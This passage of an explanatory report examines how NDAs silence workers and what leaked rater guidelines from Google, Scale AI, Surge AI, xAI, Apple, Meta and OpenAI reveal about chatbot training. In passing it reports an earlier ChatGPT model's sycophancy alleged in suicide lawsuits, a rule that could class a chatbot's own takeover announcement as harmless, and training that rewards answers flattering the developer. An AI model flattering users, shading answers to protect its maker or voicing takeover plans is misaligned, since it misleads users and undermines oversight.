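and found β to be −0.27 stars. For an industry where 60% of workers have NDAs, that means a fall of 0.16 stars from an average of about 3.5, or roughly 5%. The final version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its estimate is about 6%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

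Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, or 22% in the working paper. In the working paper, fewer than 2% of reviews used such words before the adjustment, so the increase amounts to about four more reviews in every thousand. Reviewers also wrote about 8% more in the section on an employer's drawbacks, but no more in the section on its good points.

In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs. If so, workers' ratings of their workplaces fell even as conditions improved, which suggests that workers became more candid.

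The working paper also found that the share of reviewers who concealed their job title when leaving three stars or fewer fell by 23%. This result supports the model particularly well, because people who had only become angrier would have no reason to reveal more about themselves. The model also predicted that the laws would most affect current employees and staff of small firms, who are easier to punish or identify. The estimates pointed in that direction, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

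News coverage of NDAs peaked as the states were passing the laws. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for this coverage, the laws' estimated effect on ratings shrank by a fifth. Some workers may have spoken up because they had read about NDAs, without knowing their legal rights had changed.

The results for formal complaints are less certain. Sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26%, though the increase among women alone was not statistically significant. Complaint-driven safety inspections also seemed to increase, but the estimate was imprecise and the pandemic gave workers new reasons to complain. A later study by Cheng and colleagues, cited in *Building Human Capital*, found a substantial increase in inspections prompted by whistleblowers.

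### From harassment to training decisions

The 6% figure is not the share of workers whom NDAs had silenced. If the fall came entirely from new reviewers who gave two stars on average, their reviews would have to make up about 11% of the total to lower the average by 0.16 stars. The share would be smaller if existing reviewers also became franker. Either way, this share covers only people willing to write on a website that already hides their names. More than 100 employers have sued Glassdoor to unmask reviewers, mostly without success, so the risk to reviewers was already low.

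Someone who wants to reveal a training decision has more reason to stay silent than someone who wants to review their employer on Glassdoor. Thousands of employees could have written a given complaint about a bullying manager, but perhaps a dozen people know why a developer took medical advice off its list of high-stakes domains, and a manager could question them all in an afternoon. The informant also gets less in return. Glassdoor gives reviewers access to other people's reviews, and job seekers read it for warnings, whereas a leaked line from the rater guidelines doesn't benefit its source and may interest only a few specialists.

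Both differences suggest that NDAs suppress information about training more than they suppress complaints about harassment. But the Glassdoor study can't confirm this, because the three laws let people discuss unlawful conduct while still protecting trade secrets. A rule telling raters to prefer cautious medical answers is lawful, and a developer would probably call it a trade secret. Some staff also keep such rules confidential because they think the rules would help competitors or people trying to misuse the model, and these staff might not say more even without NDAs. The study provides good evidence that legal risk keeps people from speaking, but little evidence of how much they would reveal about training without that risk.

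It carries over best where a working condition is also a fact about the model. Raters who report that they get too little time to judge an answer accurately are complaining about their job and also describing a flaw in the training data. An American rater could say so in a Glassdoor review, much as a nurse might complain of short staffing. But the three laws would not clearly protect the rater, since a tight time limit is usually legal, and they do not protect a rater in Nairobi at all.

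## What leaked instructions to raters say

Some training rules have become public despite the contracts. Since 2023, journalists have obtained instructions for people who rate models from Google, xAI, Apple, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with an internal Meta policy on acceptable chatbot answers.

The documents got out in two ways. In some cases, an insider passed them to a reporter at some personal risk. In others, a vendor kept its instructions in online files that anyone with the link could open, and reporters opened them without any insider having to risk speaking.

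Most of the documents are rater guidelines, but Meta's is a company policy for both employees and contractors that sets the outer limits of what a chatbot may produce.

| Document | First reported | How it got out | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's instructions for Bard | July 2023 | Workers shared it | Rater guidelines |
| xAI's training document for Grok | February 2025 | Reporters saw internal papers and interviewed staff | Rater guidelines |
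| Apple's preference-ranking manual | April 2025 | Anonymous tip | Rater guidelines |
| Scale AI's project files | June 2025 | Open links | Rater guidelines and staff records |
| Surge AI's safety guidance | July 2025 | Open link | Rater guidelines |
| Surge AI's website list for Claude | July 2025 | Open link | Rater guidelines |
| Meta's chatbot content standards | August 2025 | Leaked copy | Internal policy |
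| Apple's rules on sensitive topics | September 2025 | Leak from a subcontractor | Rater guidelines |
| OpenAI's guides for reading ChatGPT prompts | September 2026 | Leaked papers and a worker's account | Rater guidelines |

### Google's instructions for Bard

In 2023 contract workers gave Bloomberg some of the instructions they used to rate answers from Bard. Bloomberg put the text online with its report, Alba's *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (2023). The workers, from Appen and Accenture, stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs.

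Raters judged how helpful an answer was on six points, which included how specific, fresh and coherent it was. They also had to make sure that it contained nothing harmful or misleading. Google told them to check this using their "current knowledge or quick web search" and said they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Some tasks had a limit of three minutes. A rater earning $14 an hour, the lowest pay the report gives for Google's contractors, made 70 cents in that time.

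One example in the guidelines was an answer about Michael Jackson that dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google called the mistake "verifiably incorrect" but minor, given the question. That is a reasonable rule for film dates, since spending ten minutes on each one would leave raters time for far fewer answers and hardly help users. But the same raters also judged answers about medication doses and state laws, without expertise in either.

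The line about fact checks applied when raters were judging helpfulness, and it looks worse alone than beside the other instructions. In another task, raters compared sentences with the sources meant to support them. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes Google's warning that such sentences often "misrepresent the information" or go beyond it. The instructions also included an example about which evidence could settle the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Google did ask raters to check accuracy, though it may not have given them enough time.

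Google gave Bloomberg a similar answer. It said that workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, and that it had other ways to make answers accurate. It also said the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". That can be true even if the ratings matter a great deal, because in RLHF they affect the output indirectly, through the reward model.

The raters could not check any of this. They told Alba that they had never heard from Google directly about the AI work, and didn't know where the answers came from or where their ratings went. One rater got an answer that opened by mentioning a "knowledge cutoff in September 2021", a phrase typical of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied training Bard on ChatGPT data, which left the raters wondering why they were seeing it. Accenture would not discuss its client's work, and Appen did not respond.

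### Scale AI's open files

Scale AI, which had supplied some of InstructGPT's raters, managed projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, totaling thousands of pages. Scale or its customers had marked some of them confidential. According to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025), anyone with the link could read the documents and edit some of them. Business Insider's 2025 reporting on Scale also covered a 46-page safety training manual.

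At least seven were instruction manuals for Google. They described particular weaknesses of Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how contractors should deal with them. Scale had tried to hide the customer's name but left Google's branding on some of the files. Google had dropped the name Bard in early 2024, so these manuals were probably more than a year old when the reporters read them. The Meta files included labelled audio clips and standards for how expressive a chatbot's speech should be. Scale was running at least ten projects for xAI. One of them, "Project Xylophone", used 700 prompts on a wide range of subjects to improve Grok's conversation.

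Little in the leaked instructions would shock a user. A competitor would have found them more interesting, because a manual on a model's weak points shows what its developer can't yet do well. Separately, anyone with the link to an editable file could in principle have changed a rule, and raters might have followed the altered version without knowing it.

Scale's open spreadsheets also exposed contractors' private email addresses, with labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks". Other files recorded pay disputes and the names of people Scale had "mistakenly banned".

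Scale said that it was investigating and had turned off public sharing for documents in its systems. None of the three developers commented. The raters' obligations may not have changed. Scale had presumably broken a promise of secrecy to its customers, so under terms like those of TELUS the raters would still have had to keep the files confidential.

### Surge AI's safety guidance

Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document, "Updated Safety Guidance", which the vendor Surge AI had left in a public Google Doc. In it, Surge told workers how to mark chatbot answers on sensitive subjects and explained that most of its recent changes let chatbots "do MORE than we allowed them to do before". Surge said that workers who kept marking answers as unsafe even though the answers seemed fine to them might be "misreading the rules or overthinking it".

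Medicine was an exception to this leniency. Surge prohibited medical advice altogether and wanted a "punt disclaimer", a sentence in which the chatbot declines and sends the user to a professional. Under this rule, the rater who compared two answers about headaches would have chosen answer B, which tells the user to see a doctor and so is close to the disclaimer. Answer A gives advice, so it fails however good the advice is. She would also have chosen B under OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, but only after comparing how truthful and harmless the two answers were.

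On crime and weapons, Surge told raters to reject practical help with an illegal act but accept a general account of how people commit it. Similarly, on minorities, raters were to reject a hostile essay but allow an inoffensive joke. Raters must guess from a sentence or two whether the user is curious or dangerous. Thomas le Bonniec, who studies digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that such rules leave "a very murky, gray zone".

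Surge told raters to mark claims of AI taking over the world "Unrelated to Safety" and said they were not "a dangerous content violation". Inc. took this to mean that superintelligent AI is no cause for concern, and le Bonniec thought it reflected a belief that technology solves everything.

Both readings go too far. The raters were judging whether the text itself could hurt someone, and a user's worry about an AI takeover, or a short story about one, hurts nobody. If raters had marked such passages as unsafe, a model trained on their labels might have learned to avoid the subject, so even someone very worried about AI takeover could have written the same rule.

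However, the wording does not distinguish between a user who predicts that AI will take over and a chatbot that announces its own plan to do so. A developer would want to know about such an announcement immediately, but a rater who followed the instruction literally would have put it in the same category as short stories.

Surge took the document offline after Inc. contacted the company. A spokesperson said it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were deliberately provocative. Surge had last updated it in July 2024, only a year before the article, though the first version may have been much older. The claim about research is harder to assess. Surge addressed the guidance to contract workers, but they could have been rating answers for the company's own experiments. If so, the rules may never have affected a public chatbot. Inc. lists Google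 and OpenAI among Surge's customers, and Futurism mentions Anthropic's Claude, but neither connects the guidance with a particular model.

### The list of websites for Claude

Later that month Business Insider reported on more Surge files that were open to the public, and this time they identified the customer as Anthropic. *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* describes a spreadsheet of sites that Surge's workers could use, or had to avoid, while working on Claude. They could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but not *The New York Times* or Reddit. According to other project documents in the same Google Drive folder, the work was meant to make Claude sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately.

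Such a list can affect what a model learns to treat as good evidence. A worker checking the headache answers could have relied on pages about painkillers from the Mayo Clinic, a permitted source, but not on a Reddit thread in which patients describe how they cut down. Most doctors would approve of this, although the patients might know more about what the second week of cutting down is like.

It is less clear how much text from these sites was used to train Claude. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* calls them the "data sources" for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which raters take part. But a worker can consult a page to judge an answer without copying any of it. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial research firm Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for training.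 Whether an agreement was needed depends on what the workers did with the pages.

It is also unclear why Surge chose these sites. Even many of the permitted sites restrict copying, so Surge may not have been trying to avoid publishers who object to AI companies' use of their work.

Anthropic said Surge had made the spreadsheet without its involvement and that "we were unaware of its existence until today". Surge would not comment on that point. It said it restricted documents "where possible" and was looking into the matter. It also locked the files.

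If Anthropic's account is right, a vendor was deciding which sources counted as trustworthy for Claude without Anthropic's knowledge. That is worse for outside scrutiny than ordinary secrecy, because even if Anthropic had published every instruction it had written for raters, the vendor's would still have been missing.

### What xAI taught its tutors

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the staff who rate the chatbot Grok's answers are called tutors. Business Insider's *Inside Grok’s war on woke* draws on internal documents and on interviews with seven current and former employees, whom it does not name because they feared reprisals. New tutors had to study a training document with ten principles for rating answers. Some, such as being unbiased, would suit any developer, but others were specific to Grok, including a warning against following "popular narratives uncritically" and a rule against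 impersonating Musk unless a user asks.

Principles this broad could justify almost any rating, so the worked examples matter more. Each contains a question, Grok's answer, a short analysis and a verdict that the answer is either a model for Grok to follow or a breach of the principles.

In one example, a user asks whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answers yes, then adds, after a "however", that racism often has systemic causes and may affect marginalised groups differently. xAI rated this a violation because the "however" weakened what should have been "a hard yes". In another example, Grok lists what the US government is doing about migration at the border. xAI rated this a violation too, because the answer left out the government's critics and so did not give different viewpoints "equal value".

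But xAI also told tutors to reject answers claiming that both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". A tutor needs to know which questions have two sides before she can apply either rule, and the principles don't specify which ones. She has to work it out from the examples, so whoever picked the examples had a good deal of power over Grok's politics.

Four workers thought the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, and one of the staff described the aim as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had done similar work elsewhere, called it "very normal". The examples mostly support the four workers' view, but in one, xAI praised an answer that condemned the "one-drop rule", an old American definition of race, because it was used to justify segregation.

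Two workers also told Business Insider about a later project on "political neutrality". Tutors were to make Grok more open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories, and to watch for political correctness that no user had asked for. This account comes from the workers, whereas the ratings above come from the document itself, which tutors were still using in early 2025. xAI did not respond to the reporters.

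### Apple's changing manual

In April 2025 an anonymous source sent the trade publication Search Engine Land a 170-page Apple manual for rating digital assistants' answers. Apple had marked it confidential and titled it "Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor". According to Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* (2025), raters scored answers on criteria including truthfulness, harmfulness, conciseness and overall satisfaction.

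Search Engine Land summarised the manual without posting it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) points out that version 3.1 had already been on the web for some time, so perhaps anyone who wanted the text could have read most of it there. Apple released that version on 23 September 2024, the next one seven weeks later, and version 3.3 eleven weeks after that. A leaked manual may therefore be out of date by the time anyone writes about it.

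These revisions became a political issue in September. Politico obtained guidelines from Transperfect, a subcontractor with about 200 annotation workers in Barcelona, and compared a 2024 version with one from March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the White House. According to Particle News, Politico found that Apple had added Gaza, Taiwan, vaccines and elections to the sensitive topics and referred to Trump more often. Apple had also removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". A new category, "Apple Brand Impacts", told workers to treat questions about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive.

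Both companies denied that Apple had changed its policy. Apple said its work followed its published principles, and Transperfect said it had received more than 70 routine updates in a year. AppleInsider, which took Apple's side, noted that neither company denied that the guidelines change regularly. The new version did give workers different instructions, so the disagreement is largely over whether to call the changes a new policy.

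Politico's stronger claim, that Apple was responding to Trump's return, is hard to establish from two versions of the instructions. With 70 updates in a year, some were bound to come soon after any given event. To test the claim, an outsider would need the versions in between and the reasons for each edit. Apple's rule-writers have that information, but Transperfect's raters probably don't.

Whatever the motive for the category covering Apple's own reputation, a user who asks an assistant about the company that made it would want to know that someone has written special instructions for the answer. "Sensitive" might mean only that raters should insist on neutral wording, or it might mean that they should reward answers that avoid the subject.

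### Meta's limits for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a Meta document of more than 200 pages covering the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the report, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

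The standards were permissive elsewhere too. Despite a general ban on hate speech, chatbots could write an argument that one race is less intelligent than another if a user asked for it. They could invent a damaging medical story about a living public figure if they added that it was untrue. Meta allowed images of milder violence, such as a punch, but not of death or gore. Chatbots were to refuse some requests for sexualised pictures of a celebrity and answer one by drawing her holding a very large fish instead.

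Meta stated in the document that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, which in practice distinguishes the policy from a set of rater guidelines. The policy also barred definitive medical advice in phrases such as "I recommend". The long answer about headaches could comply if it described how people cut down on painkillers without recommending that the user do so, and the short answer would comply too. A rater choosing between them would still need a guideline to know which one Meta preferred. But a policy of this kind can apply more widely than any one set of guidelines, since it covered both employees and contractors whenever they were building or training Meta's models.

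Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. They may not have read every example in the 200 pages, just as Sam Altman may not have read all of the Aestas agreement he signed. But with so many reviewers, it is hard to blame the error on one careless author.

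Stone said that Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters asked about. The company was rewriting the document but declined to provide the new version, so the public has to rely on Meta's account of what changed.

After the leak, US Senator Markey, who had already asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, repeated the demand in a letter that quoted the standards. Earlier reports had mostly described what the chatbots did, but he could now cite what Meta had permitted in writing. The programmer Willison (2025) found the contents grim. He understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but regretted it, because he considered such documents "some of the best documentation out there" of how a system should behave.

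### OpenAI's instructions in 2026

Most of the 2026 leaks concern OpenAI, and they show contractors doing more varied work than choosing between two answers. In January, Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* described instructions from OpenAI and Handshake AI, a supplier of training data. Contractors were to upload real files from their jobs, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code, each with the request that led to it. OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time.

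Many such files belong to an employer. OpenAI told contractors to remove personal details and confidential material first, and offered a ChatGPT-based "scrubbing" tool. Each contractor still had to decide what her employer would consider secret, and she may have signed an NDA with that employer as well. If she guessed wrong, the employer would presumably complain against her first.

Project documents about specialised occupations appeared in March. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) reports that contractors with experience in fields such as animal husbandry, aviation and music composition wrote tasks resembling their real work. One contractor said everybody knew they were "basically training AI to replace us".

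The fullest leak came in September, when Cox revealed Project Lily, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. The leaked documents included instruction guides and the rating system, and a person who worked on the prompts also spoke to him. Contractors pick a task from a dashboard and read the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where they live. The contractors write down what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible answers.

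According to one guide, an excellent answer is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors were also teaching ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Lawsuits allege that an earlier ChatGPT model's excessive agreeableness contributed to several suicides, so too much warmth can be dangerous, but a curt reply to someone in distress may be no better. Two conscientious raters could easily disagree about whether the same answer is "appropriately" warm.

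OpenAI said it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them, and has acknowledged that the filter makes mistakes. The guides told contractors to report any personal details that got through, and any safety concerns. Cox saw real prompts but quoted none, to protect his source. Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models.

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described another internal document, for contractors who check other contractors' work. According to one of the documents Cox obtained, more than ten thousand people were on such projects. The reviewers' job included catching colleagues who let a chatbot do their rating. They could not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or use AI detectors, which the document called unreliable. Google's raters at GlobalLogic,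 by contrast, were told to ask Gemini when they didn't know something.

The document also told reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," on the grounds that people who know the signs can hide them more easily. That is sensible, but the signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and fast work, all of which an honest person may produce. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that reviewers suspect 80% of them but also 5% of everyone else. They will then suspect 400 people who used AI and 475 who did not. The document did tell reviewers to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", which should reduce the mistakes. But a contractor who is wrongly suspected cannot rebut the evidence against her, because reviewers may not tell her what it is.

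Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI to complete projects and that it removes people once it confirms they have done so. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox of sometimes choosing answers at random or picking the worst one on purpose. Even a complete copy of the guidelines would not reveal this. The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. The effect depends on how a developer uses the ratings. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it had a single person judge most comparisons, so in those cases no other rater would have outvoted someone who deliberately chose the worst answer.

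## What the leaks add to what developers publish

The public rarely sees the guidelines that raters use, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. Some of the leaked instructions add little to these documents, while others cover matters that no developer has written about publicly.

### Published rules for the model

When OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, it planned to use the document as guidelines for researchers and "AI trainers" working on RLHF (*Introducing the Model Spec*). The October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, including a "chain of command" for cases where OpenAI, a business building on the model and a user want different things. Nobody can override the rule against helping to make a bomb, but a user can override the usual rule against abuse by asking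 for insults as a joke.

OpenAI also publishes worked examples. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer begins the plan, and the rejected one starts by asking whether such a company is ethical. xAI's training document for Grok's tutors had the same format, an answer followed by a verdict. Anyone can read OpenAI's examples and object to them, but outsiders learned of xAI's only because insiders talked to reporters.

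OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec leaves out the training recipe and does not try to cover "every internal policy distinction". OpenAI also writes it as much as three months ahead of its models' behavior. A user who sees ChatGPT break a published rule therefore can't tell whether training has yet to catch up, training went wrong, or an unpublished policy qualifies the rule.

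Under the leaked guide from OpenAI's Project Lily, answers were supposed to be "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which is close to the "context-appropriate warmth" OpenAI describes in its account of the Spec. On this point, the contractors seem to have worked to a standard the company had already made public. The new information in the leak was that they were reading real users' chats.

Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. It calls the document "a crucial part of our model training process" but warns that Claude may not always live up to it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), the company uses the constitution to generate training data, including rankings of answers. When a model ranks answers by these principles, the constitution serves much the same purpose as guidelines for human raters, and the public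 can read it.

But Anthropic also pays people to judge answers. For Claude 4, released in 2025, Anthropic listed human feedback among its training methods and "paid contractors" among its sources of data. It has not published what share of the rankings came from people, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's training followed the published text and how much followed instructions only a vendor's workers have seen.

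### What they publish about the people who rate

System cards, the reports that developers release with new models, usually mention raters only in a brief phrase, which shows little beyond the fact that people took part. OpenAI's card for its o3 model, for example, mentions data that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

European law now requires more systematic disclosure from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. They must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends this to the data for alignment and fine-tuning, the stages where raters work. Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Commission designed the template to keep confidential "the precise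 manner in which providers curate the data and train their models", which probably includes rater guidelines.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, shows how little a company may disclose about rating in the form. Anthropic mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" once as a type of text and once as a type of image data, but does not explain who expressed the preferences. Under "other sources of data", where a reader might look for paid raters, it lists only physical texts it had acquired.

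Other companies' summaries have problems too. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) studied how well companies were meeting the requirement in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The AI Accountability Lab's page about their research, *GPAI Training Transparency*, describes vague and incomplete information and, on a preliminary count, 46 models with no summary. Better compliance would help copyright holders more than it would help someone asking about raters, because of what the template leaves out.

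The most informative official figure on the size of the workforce came out incidentally, when Anthropic explained a safety failure. In August 2026 the company reported that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people used the platforms in that time and generated some 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 each. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded that many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

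### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The fullest comparison between companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by academics at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for whether they disclose particular facts about their main model. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's and xAI's, from public material with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

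Three of the indicators concern data work. A company earns one point for naming its five largest sources of new human-made data, one for disclosing the instructions it gave them, and one for disclosing the workers' pay, location and protections. The table compares these points with those for publishing how a model should behave.

| Company and model | Behaviour policy (of 4) | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data work (3 of those 12) |
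|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The four developers with widely used chatbots scored well on behaviour but zero on data work. OpenAI gave no information on any of the three points, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Anthropic said it used its own teams and various vendors, and that further details were proprietary. Google cited safety and security. It also pointed to industry guidance it had helped develop, which calls for giving workers "verified instructions", but it did not disclose the instructions (Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*).

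Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic no credit for the rater instructions it published with its earlier RLHF research, because nobody outside the company could tell whether they were still in use. That seems right, since a reader who relied on OpenAI's 2022 guidelines to understand a 2026 model couldn't tell whether those still applied either.

A full score on the index would still leave gaps. The indicator on instructions covers what a developer tells its vendor, so a company could earn the point without disclosing what the vendor added. It could even earn the point on workers' conditions by admitting that it did not know them. Because the index measures disclosure, a company that published very low pay rates would score higher than one that paid well but did not publish its rates.

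The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but changes to the index weaken this as evidence of growing secrecy. Wan and colleagues replaced or rewrote most of the indicators, made several harder, and left only nine unchanged. The drop in participation is better evidence. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies approached submitted a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Ordinary documents such as technical reports can also be late or missing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was slow to produce one for Gemini 2.5.

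IBM's perfect score on data work shows that a company can answer all three questions and stay in business. OpenAI might take on more risk by answering them, because it runs a popular chatbot that people try to trick, while IBM sells mainly to other companies.

### Which source answers which question

The next table lists what an outsider needs to know about a model's raters and their rules. It covers recent models from the large developers. Leaks here include workers' accounts to journalists or researchers.

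| What an outsider needs to know | Answered by | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| How many people rated, and in which countries | Official document, in part | Anthropic's figure of about 50,000, without countries |
| What they earned | Leak | Rates at some vendors |
| What expertise they had | Leak, in part | Some Bard raters judged medication doses without medical expertise |
| Who screened them | Official document, in part | Vendors did it for Anthropic, often poorly |
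| What conduct the developer wants | Official document | The Model Spec and Claude's constitution |
| The wording raters worked from | Leak | Several guidelines, mostly in extracts |
| How long they had for each answer | Leak | Three minutes for some Bard tasks |
| Whether training and testing used different rules | Neither | OpenAI's 2022 paper covers only InstructGPT |
| How the developer combined conflicting ratings | Neither | Nothing recent |
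| When the rules changed | Leak, in part | Dates of some Apple versions |
| Who changed them, and why | Neither | Which departments approved Meta's standards, but no reasons for edits |

Raters could not answer most of the remaining questions even if they were willing to break their NDAs. Only the developer's own staff could leak that information.

### What only the leaks revealed

Published documents describe a good answer, but not how much time a rater has to recognise one. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction from a user or business can change. But a rater with three minutes to judge answers about drug interactions may still reward one that only sounds true.

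Dias found tighter time limits in Brazil, where Appen's workers classified posts and advertisements for Meta. They had to classify 40 an hour for $3.50, which left 90 seconds for each. The subjects included politics and catastrophic floods, and some workers used ChatGPT to keep up. Because they were checking social media content, their case is only indirect evidence about chatbot training, but it shows how a time limit can undermine a rule that looks sensible. A company may believe it is buying human judgment but receive a chatbot's, and nobody could learn this from reading the guidelines.

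Leaks have also shown how companies apply principles that few people would dispute to contested subjects. For example, xAI told tutors that a question about racism against white people deserved "a hard yes". OpenAI publishes some of its difficult cases, but it selects them and deliberately keeps the number small.

Of all its rules, a company has the least reason to publish those that protect itself. Apple's leaked guidelines classed questions about its own brand and executives as a sensitive topic. OpenAI promises in the Model Spec that it will never use system messages, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. An outsider with access to those messages could check the promise. But a company can also train a model to protect its reputation by rewarding answers that flatter it, and the evidence would then be in the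 rater guidelines rather than in a system message.

Even the developer may not know some of the rules. Anthropic told Business Insider that it didn't know about Surge AI's list of websites for work on Claude. A developer that wanted to publish all the rules behind its model would first have to collect them from its vendors.

### Why a leaked guideline is weak evidence about a model

A guideline records what a company told raters to do, but some raters ignore it, like the contractor who admitted to deliberately choosing the worst answer. The model may also learn something other than what the raters rewarded, as happened in the experiment by Buyl and colleagues. OpenAI similarly warns about its own published rules that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, and that no training process can cover every case.

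Many leaked documents are also undated, old or from small projects. The 700 prompts in xAI's Project Xylophone equal about 2% of the number used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and are negligible next to the 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's platforms. A small project can still matter if it is the only one on a subject, but a reporter who finds one manual seldom knows how many others there were.

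The documents that reach the public are also a biased sample. Reporters get what a careless vendor left unsecured or an unhappy worker copied, and they write about the parts that will interest readers, so a manual that told raters to correct spelling and be polite would not make the news. None of the leaked documents described above came from a Chinese developer, though Alibaba and DeepSeek each earned only two of the twelve points for data acquisition. An absence of leaks may mean that a company's rules are harmless, that its security is good, or that its workers are frightened.

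Readers also often depend on a journalist's selection. A reporter may have good reasons to summarise a document without posting it, but then readers cannot check whether the rest of the document qualifies a striking line. Google's line about fact checks, for instance, looked worse on its own than beside its other instructions for Bard.

Published documents have the opposite bias from leaks, because companies choose what goes into them. But they are complete and dated, and outsiders can test models against them. OpenAI has released a small set of test scenarios designed to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. Anyone testing a leaked rule has to design their own test, often from a single quoted sentence.

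### Tracing one rule into a model

The list of websites for Claude is a good rule to trace because it is specific. Workers could use Bloomberg but not *The New York Times*. To find out whether this made a released version of Claude trust Bloomberg more, a researcher would need records from two companies.

She would need Surge to provide the spreadsheet's edit history, to establish when the rule applied, and the workers' task logs, to see whether they obeyed it. The logs should also show what the workers produced. If they wrote answers with citations, Claude could have learned directly to cite Bloomberg. If they only looked things up before choosing between two answers, any effect would be weaker.

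A developer may reject a batch of data or use it only for an experiment. Anthropic would have to supply its delivery records to show whether it accepted the data, and its training records to show whether the data went into a released model and how much was used.

Each of these links can fail, and the leaked spreadsheet alone proves none of them. Suppose the researcher thinks each of four steps has an 80% chance of having happened, given that the earlier ones did: the workers followed the list, their work reflected it, Anthropic used the data in a release, and the model picked up the preference. The chance that all four happened is then about 41%.

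Meanwhile, she could test the model without anyone's permission. She could write 1,000 pairs of equally good news passages, randomly label one passage in each pair Bloomberg and the other *The New York Times*, and ask Claude which it would rather cite. If the labels made no difference, Claude should choose Bloomberg about 500 times, and the count would rarely fall outside 469 to 531.

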